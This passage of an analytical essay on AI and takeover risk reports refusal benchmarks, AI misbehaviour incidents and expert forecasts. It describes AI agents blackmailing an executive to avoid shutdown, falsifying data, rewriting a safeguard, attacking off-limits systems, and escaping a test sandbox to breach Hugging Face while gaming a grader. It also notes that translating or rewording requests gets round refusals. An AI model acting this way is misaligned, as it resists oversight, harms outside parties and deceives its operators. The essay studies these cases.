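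The averages matter less to a power-seeker than the most compliant model he can find. Models' average refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranged from 1 to 35 per cent. Models that refused more of these requests also tended to refuse more of the requests that would not shift power, so PowerBench partly measures general caution. There was only weak evidence that models refused more often when the user was already dominant, although further gains by such a user may be the most dangerous.

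Models refused more often when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by other responses) roughly doubled for every type of power shift and rose by about 43 per cent for the control requests. This might make it harder for a misaligned AI to recruit other models, but Martorell and colleagues point out that it also gives AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

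Nationality also affected the models' responses, but they did not favour their developer's own country. Both American and Chinese models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. They favoured Americans when nobody would lose power. They also resisted helping Chinese users take power from China's allies or from neutral countries, but showed no overall bias for or against China. These effects were small. Swapping the American and Chinese sides of a request changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

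On average, refusal rates varied little by language, differing by at most 5 percentage points across eight languages. But individual models refused noticeably more in some languages than in others, and which languages those were varied by model. A user whose request is refused in English might therefore succeed by translating it.

He could also just keep asking. PowerBench records only the first answer. Suppose a model refuses 41.3 per cent of the time and each rewording gives it a fresh chance to comply. The chance that it refuses five versions in a row is

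$$0.413^5 \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1 per cent. A model that has refused a request once will probably refuse similar ones, so the true figure would be higher, but the first answer still overstates how well refusals would hold up against a determined user. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test of eight models, turning it on made them refuse less.

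### Agents that exceed their instructions

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an early and much-discussed test of defiance, gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the result shows what models could do in that situation, not how often they would do it at work.

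More recent tests mostly check whether an agent stays within its limits while doing a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a second AI that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system when its assigned hacking task is extremely hard | 55% | 0% |
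| Follows improper instructions it finds on a message board | 52% | 0% |

The message board test involves a different failure, in which an agent obeys someone with no authority over it. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages or emails. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol. If an army relied on such agents, an outsider could take control of them even if the agents had no goals of their own.

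OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 internal programming tasks. It flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063 per cent of Astra's attempts and 0.135 per cent of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to release emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra's rate is low, but an organisation that ran a million such tasks a day would still have about 630 of these incidents daily. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it.

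The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less reassuring results. It gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other targets on the simulated internet. In some runs, it used fake identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project, making useful contributions to win their trust before writing malicious code for the project. These attacks needed persuasion as well as hacking, although the people Astra deceived weren't real.

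In further results published on 28 September 2026, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Astra had done better than Sol in OpenAI's own test of off-limits attacks. Astra may hold back in one kind of situation but not another, or it may be able to complete attacks that a weaker model would fail at. Either way, a score of zero on one test doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave on another.

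Astra attacked those targets to solve the problem its user had set. That is closer to reckless obedience than to rebellion, and it doesn't show that Astra wanted power for itself. But it fits the part of Christiano's account in which a system trained to succeed at hard tasks treats limits as obstacles.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found behaviour that looks more like defiance. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or didn't disclose what it had done. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the AIs' welfare.

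### What the tests leave out

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how well aligned it is.

Test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of the runs in which it said it was being tested. Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was a simulation and sometimes spotted mistakes in it, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody would be hurt. But models can be wrong about whether their actions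 have real effects. In hacking tests that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

A model could also hide its abilities. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Astra has done this undetected when testers told it to, but that doesn't show it would do so without being asked.

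The wording of instructions matters at least as much as awareness. When AISI said more clearly that the internet was off limits, Astra's attacks fell from 12 per cent of runs to 2 in 500. In OpenAI's tests of ordinary office work, a written policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8 per cent. Legitimate operators can therefore prevent many failures by giving clear instructions, but this offers no protection against a power-seeker who writes the instructions himself.

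Köbis and colleagues asked AIs to commit petty fraud, and Martorell and colleagues asked them for advice on legal ways to gain power. Neither study tested whether an AI would obey an order to use force against a legislature, so their results can't be used to estimate the chance of obedience that mattered so much in the ten-unit example.

A refusal in a chat doesn't reveal much about a model that its owner can retrain, because a little extra training can undo the refusal. Developers already adjust refusals for legitimate reasons. For example, OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users OpenAI considers risky. Someone in charge of training could presumably make the model refuse fewer of his own requests.

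A more informative experiment would give testers the same access as the model's owner. They could measure how much retraining it takes before a model will help with a coup, and whether the retrained model still passes the checks an army would run before buying it. If a model resisted a thousand clever prompts but complied after an afternoon of retraining, its safeguards would prevent misuse by ordinary users but not by its owner.

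### The same refusal, scored two ways

If a military AI refused on principle to secure the Capitol for the general in Davidson's scenario, researchers who study coups would count this as a success. Those who study loss of control might count it as a failure, because an armed machine would have disobeyed the person authorised to command it.

Researchers already interpret refusals as both safeguards and risks. A refusal to help someone seize power looks like a safeguard, but a model that refused to help with AI safety research could obstruct efforts to correct it, so AISI also checks for those refusals. It found very few by Astra and no unprompted sabotage of the research.

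The danger posed by an AI's refusal depends largely on how it refuses. Members of Alpha refused openly in 1991, telling their commander that they would not join the assault in Moscow. If an AI openly declines an order, does nothing else and lets people switch it off, its legitimate operators are delayed but can correct any mistake. An AI that pretends to comply while falsifying data is much more dangerous, even if it does so to thwart a tyrant, because no legitimate operator could be sure when it would do the same to them. Blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down goes well beyond refusal. Tests should therefore record whether a model declined openly, deceived its operator or resisted correction, as well as whether it did the task.

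Researchers should also give the same order in lawful and unlawful circumstances, because a high refusal rate is useful only if the AI refuses the right orders. Unlawful orders are rare, so even a low error rate on lawful orders can make most refusals mistaken. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and an AI refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. In 100,000 orders, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 999, so about 91 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes.

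Commanders who saw mostly mistaken refusals would reasonably ask the developer to make the AI more obedient. If the developer did this by making the AI less likely to refuse orders in general, the safeguard might be gone before anyone attempted a coup.

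## What deployed systems have done so far

AI has already helped governments control people, and AI agents have broken into real companies' systems without being told to. None of these cases came close to the takeover of a country, but they show which steps towards one have happened outside the laboratory.

### Surveillance of citizens and officials in China

The best evidence that AI can help rulers keep power comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studies police purchases of facial-recognition AI in China. The paper takes 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matches them by place and date with local security agencies' contracts with AI companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

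Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. Whether it worked is harder to establish, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and police budgets have no influence on it. They tested whether such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, the test was

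$$U_{it} = \beta W_{it} + \gamma\, W_{it} A_{i,t-1} + \text{other factors},$$

where $U_{it}$ is unrest in area $i$ in quarter $t$, $W_{it}$ is how far the weather favours unrest, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is the amount of AI the police had acquired by the previous quarter. A negative $\gamma$ means that police AI weakens the effect of the weather, and Beraja and colleagues found that it was negative. AI that other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had bought made no such difference. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI were calmer simply because they were richer or more modern.

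Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, real example of a government using AI to reduce its need for people who might refuse orders. The technology didn't remove that need, since officers still had to make the arrests.

The purchases strengthened the AI industry too. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country may therefore make surveillance cheaper and better in others.

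Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. The Communist Party had been in power for more than 60 years before their data begin, so the study shows AI helping an established regime, but not whether AI would help somebody seize power. The news database may also miss some unrest, although the researchers argue that the authorities generally haven't censored reports of local protests.

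The state had less success when it used AI to detect corruption among its own officials. Local governments began to withdraw Zero Trust, the anti-corruption system, in 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that year that it operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. The system was poor at showing why it had flagged someone, and most of the officials it flagged kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

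One plausible reason for the difference is that facial recognition helped the officials who bought it, while Zero Trust threatened the officials whose cooperation it needed. Two systems are too few to prove this. But if it is right, a ruler will find it easier to automate control of the public than of his own subordinates, who are better placed to remove him.

### Espionage with fewer spies

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each operation.

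If AI does a fraction $a$ of the work, the same staff can run $1/(1-a)$ times as many operations, which is five times as many at 80 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent. A spy agency could also run the same number of operations with a fifth or a tenth of the people, so fewer of them could leak or defect. A coup plotter would want this advantage from AI, although a spy agency can usually find willing staff without AI.

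The hackers couldn't fully rely on Claude. They had to convince it that it was working for a legitimate security company, and it sometimes gave them passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its account.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has also tried to limit what its own government can do with Claude. In July 2025 it was one of four American AI companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In later negotiations it asked the department to exclude two uses of Claude: fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental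 rights. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

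Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the first designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

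On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning. The majority held that this law doesn't require the government to show bad intent, so the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern that Claude might be unreliable. As evidence, the government said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the government a possible operation would break the terms of use. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

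Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In mid-November its challenge was still pending and the designation still applied. The Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars.

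None of this shows that the Pentagon was planning to use AI against Americans. A government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, since voters can remove the government but not the company's managers. Anthropic feared that a government might misuse AI that never refused, while the Pentagon feared a supplier that could alter the AI it relied on. The court gave weight to the Pentagon's concern. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

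Anthropic's refusal did little to constrain the Pentagon, because other companies were willing to supply it. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The Chinese leadership similarly overcame General Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989 by finding other commanders. The ruling may also discourage AI developers from building refusals into their models, because it lets the government treat a model's past refusals as evidence that the model is unsafe to buy.

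### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI acting beyond its instructions began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

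Many of the tasks were impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents that caused the incident were mostly working on tasks from this group. They rarely gave up, and some looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including material related to such tests.

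OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

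The agents said they joined mainly to find out how OpenAI would grade them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent, but didn't have time to check its work carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
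| Passwords or computer access that agents could share | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many of the agents already had their flags, but they looked for a way to deceive the grader because they expected it to also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so these agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

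The incident came closest to the power-seeking that Carlsmith and others predict when the agents sought shared passwords and access. They sought them because they were useful for many purposes, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work, but their goal was to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

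Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might help reach the goal. Another considered the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a quotation in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong post reporting the findings.

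Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, which is relevant to how AI systems might coordinate. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest. Human plotters have found such cooperation much harder to get, as the hesitation of the Soviet units in 1991 shows. But cooperating was easier for the agents, because none of them faced prison or death. They also got in one another's way, and one coordinating agent's group ignored requests to pause.

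Training seems to have encouraged much of this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run, it found that complex kinds of cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced them. This supports Christiano's account of how pursuing high scores can teach a model to ignore limits, but not the further step in which a model acquires a goal that lasts for years.

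### How the attack ended

No one at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

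Agents then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

There had been earlier chances to intervene. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another one, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the affected system, which erased the messages, and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

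The direct damage was limited. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. But in under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to broad control over several groups of Hugging Face's machines, so a company that took a day to respond would have been too late to contain them.

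OpenAI's agents were responsible for other breaches in 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes unauthorised access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Another intrusion followed on 20 September, weeks after OpenAI had announced new safeguards.

### Who commands armed drones and robots

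AI agents have broken into computers, but humans still command nearly all armed machines. Some weapons do choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives into whatever is transmitting them. But a person decides where and when to launch it, and it can only attack radar transmitters.

The war in Ukraine has made drones far more common, but most are still not autonomous. Ukraine's security service used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each had its own pilot. Some newer drones use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch towards a target that a pilot has chosen, so they can still reach it if the radio link is jammed.

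Software is beginning to reduce the number of people needed to carry out an attack. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using a system in which small groups of drones decide among themselves when each one strikes, so three people could run an operation that would otherwise have taken nine. People still chose the target and authorised the attack, but a commander who needs a smaller crew has fewer subordinates who might refuse an order.

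Outside observers often struggle to tell how independently a drone acted. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that these drones could attack without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether they had done so in this case. US policy, revised in 2023, doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It leaves much room for disagreement about what is appropriate.

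Humanoid robots are much further from forming an army. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025, fewer than the number of soldiers in a typical army division. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots at an event in October 2024, people helped control them remotely. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company was not yet making significant use of Optimus in its factories.

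Musk has nevertheless raised the question of who would control large numbers of such machines. Wired reported that on a call with Tesla investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could oust him after he built "this enormous robot army". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it, though not control. About two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay package that could raise his stake in Tesla to around a quarter if the company meets a series of targets, including delivering a million robots.

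Musk was talking about robots for factories and homes, and he was asking for votes in a company, not command of soldiers. His question also shows that shareholders could still remove him. But a manufacturer that can update its robots' software after selling them keeps some control over them. If armies or police forces came to depend on such robots, that control could matter far more than anyone's shareholding.

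### Comparing the harm so far

The cases differ in scale, intention, harm and how easily people could undo the damage.

| | Police AI in China | 2025 espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Security agencies | Hackers, probably working for a state | OpenAI set the test, but nobody intended the attack |
| Scale | Cities across the country, over years | About 30 targets | About 700 agents, over several days |
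| Main harm | Less freedom to protest | Stolen information | Stolen information and costly repairs |
| Reversibility | Governments could remove the systems, but not undo past arrests | Victims can change passwords, but not recover secrets | OpenAI shut down the model and the companies rebuilt their systems |

On this evidence, people using AI have done more harm than AI acting beyond its instructions. The Chinese police systems affect far more people, have lasted much longer, and work as their buyers intended. OpenAI had good reason to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but a government that benefits from surveillance has little reason to give it up.

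However, this comparison covers only past harm, and the two had very unequal opportunities to cause it. Police forces had weapons, prisons and legal authority long before they bought AI. The agents at OpenAI had none of these and started in test environments that the company believed were sealed. A fairer comparison would measure how often each misuses the access it has, but nobody has those figures.

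No government has fallen to a person using AI or to an AI acting on its own. Nobody has used machines to replace the soldiers that a coup would need, and no AI system has tried to keep power over people who were resisting it. The absence of a takeover is weak evidence of safety, because agents able to do what OpenAI's did are new. Even if such agents created a 20 per cent risk of a takeover each year, there would be an 80 per cent chance of getting through the first year without one.

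### Who reports what

The number of known cases also depends on who discovers them and chooses to publish:

$$\text{known cases} = \text{actual cases} \times \text{share discovered and disclosed}.$$

Public records may undercount rulers' abuses of AI more than incidents caused by AI agents. AI companies have published long reports on their own failures, but rulers who use AI to find and arrest their opponents seldom publish anything comparable. As a hypothetical example, suppose 3 of 100 serious abuses by rulers became public, along with 6 of 10 serious incidents caused by AI agents. The public would know of twice as many incidents as abuses, although abuses were ten times as common.

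Known cases of misuse will also tend to overrepresent commercial models, even if the most careful governments avoid them. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the hackers used its service, so it could examine their activity. A government that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no record of its activity with an outside company.

Companies don't disclose everything either. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions into US government websites, which OpenAI had missed. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, according to Görgen, and left it off a list of incidents it published days later. Companies have commercial reasons to hide embarrassing failures, but they may sometimes gain from publicity about how capable their models are.

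Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company chose the dates that the investigators could cover, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that the report notes any removals that were important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and transcripts too long for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

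METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators of government abuses have even less information. Beraja and colleagues could study facial recognition in China only because the finance ministry maintained a database of government contracts that they could search. If the ministry closed that database, the police could go on using AI as before, but outsiders would know less about how they use it.

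## What experts and forecasters estimate

Because no takeover has happened, any estimate of how likely one is has to rely on people's judgement. A few people have estimated one danger or the other in some detail, and several organisations have surveyed larger groups.

### Who might end up in control

For human takeover, nonplus estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem. An oligarchy of a hundred families would not count, and a general who seized one country would count only if he went on to control everyone else's future.

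Heads of government account for most of the danger in nonplus's estimate. The ruler of an autocracy might pull ahead of every democracy in AI, or a democracy's elected leader might form a partnership with a top AI company. Nonplus gives these two routes the highest probabilities. An autocrat has already overcome most of the checks at home and mainly has to beat other countries, which may make the first route look likely. China would have to close a gap in AI computing power that Forethought puts at about nine to one, though it has the rest of the century to do so.

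Routes involving the leader of an AI company total only about 8 per cent. The main reason nonplus gives is that domestic officials would probably notice a company's growing power and could block it. A company that works with the president avoids that obstacle, which helps explain why the partnership is one of the two largest routes.

Hadshar notes in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, which announces her 80,000 Hours profile, that people in the field disagree about whether a company's chief executive or a head of state is the main worry. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team that wrote AI 2027, two detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could in effect become dictator of the world. But someone who put the chance at 8 per cent could also call it all-too-plausible, so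 the two views may be closer than they sound.

The 23 per cent is mostly guesswork, as nonplus admits. The wide ranges around it combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into smaller guesses helps readers see which one they disagree with, but it adds no evidence, and small changes to the inputs can change the result a lot. In the earlier example, a takeover with four independent steps had about a 6 per cent chance of success if each step had a 50 per cent chance. At 70 per cent per step, it would have a 24 per cent chance. Few people could say with confidence whether 50 or 70 per cent is right for a step such as "the courts fail to stop him".

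Other guesses are much higher. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong post, gives a probability of more than 50 per cent that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. It uses a simulation in which public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can't keep up with the pace of displacement, and the chance to intervene closes around 2027. The author also expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. Stable autocracy is a looser category than control by fewer than 25 people, so the two estimates could differ widely without contradicting each other.

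### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the fastest route. He still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses, but gives no number for that case.

Christiano's timescale is also much shorter. He sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. According to Zvi, Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate covers only whether such a system could exist, and the system might not use that power. If the year passes without one, that will count only slightly against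 Christiano's forecast, since he already thought this outcome twice as likely as the alternative.

Most other well-known estimates are for extinction. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited that figure when he called for action (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In September 2026, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent (Insider.gr, *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article). An AI could take over and leave people alive, so someone who gives 15 per cent for extinction might give a higher figure for takeover.

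### What surveys of researchers can add

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them, after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

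The general question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

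These answers don't cleanly measure fear of AI takeover, because a respondent who worried about a dictator with an AI army could reasonably have counted that as a permanent loss of human power. The data are also old. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues it drew from.

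Small changes in a question can also shift the answer by decades. The median respondent expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own subject, their estimates of political catastrophe deserve at least as much caution.

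AI Impacts came closer to asking about both dangers in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. It asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, including authoritarian control, the manipulation of public opinion, and a powerful AI with the wrong goals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of those who answered thought AI boosting authoritarian control deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. On a separate question, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The concern ratings don't measure probability, because somebody might be extremely concerned about authoritarian control because it already happens, and about misaligned AI because it would be worse if it ever happened.

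In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts from 37 countries gave probabilities on both subjects. They considered 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method. They answered anonymously, saw how others had reasoned and then revised their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continued, and named their top three concerns. The probabilities below come from Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* and the concerns from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

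| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 23.5% |

Concentration of power ranks below dangerous capabilities in the first column and above them in the second, so the ranking isn't stable even within one panel. The categories also don't match the two kinds of takeover. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, hacking and weapons development, whether a person misuses them or an AI acts against human goals. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms, and a financial crisis could cause losses of $100 billion without a takeover.

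Adding up the panel's figures would make matters worse. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10 per cent. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

If all the categories described the same event, the combined figure would be 10 per cent. The researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

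Forecasters have also considered political outcomes much milder than 25 people controlling the future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, the current number (China and Russia). The experts therefore seem to think fast AI progress would endanger democracy.

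In autumn 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance between 60 and 80 per cent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, while others thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

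The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October. Most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 64 per cent also found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so evidently some of those who worry most about human misuse take this danger seriously too. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

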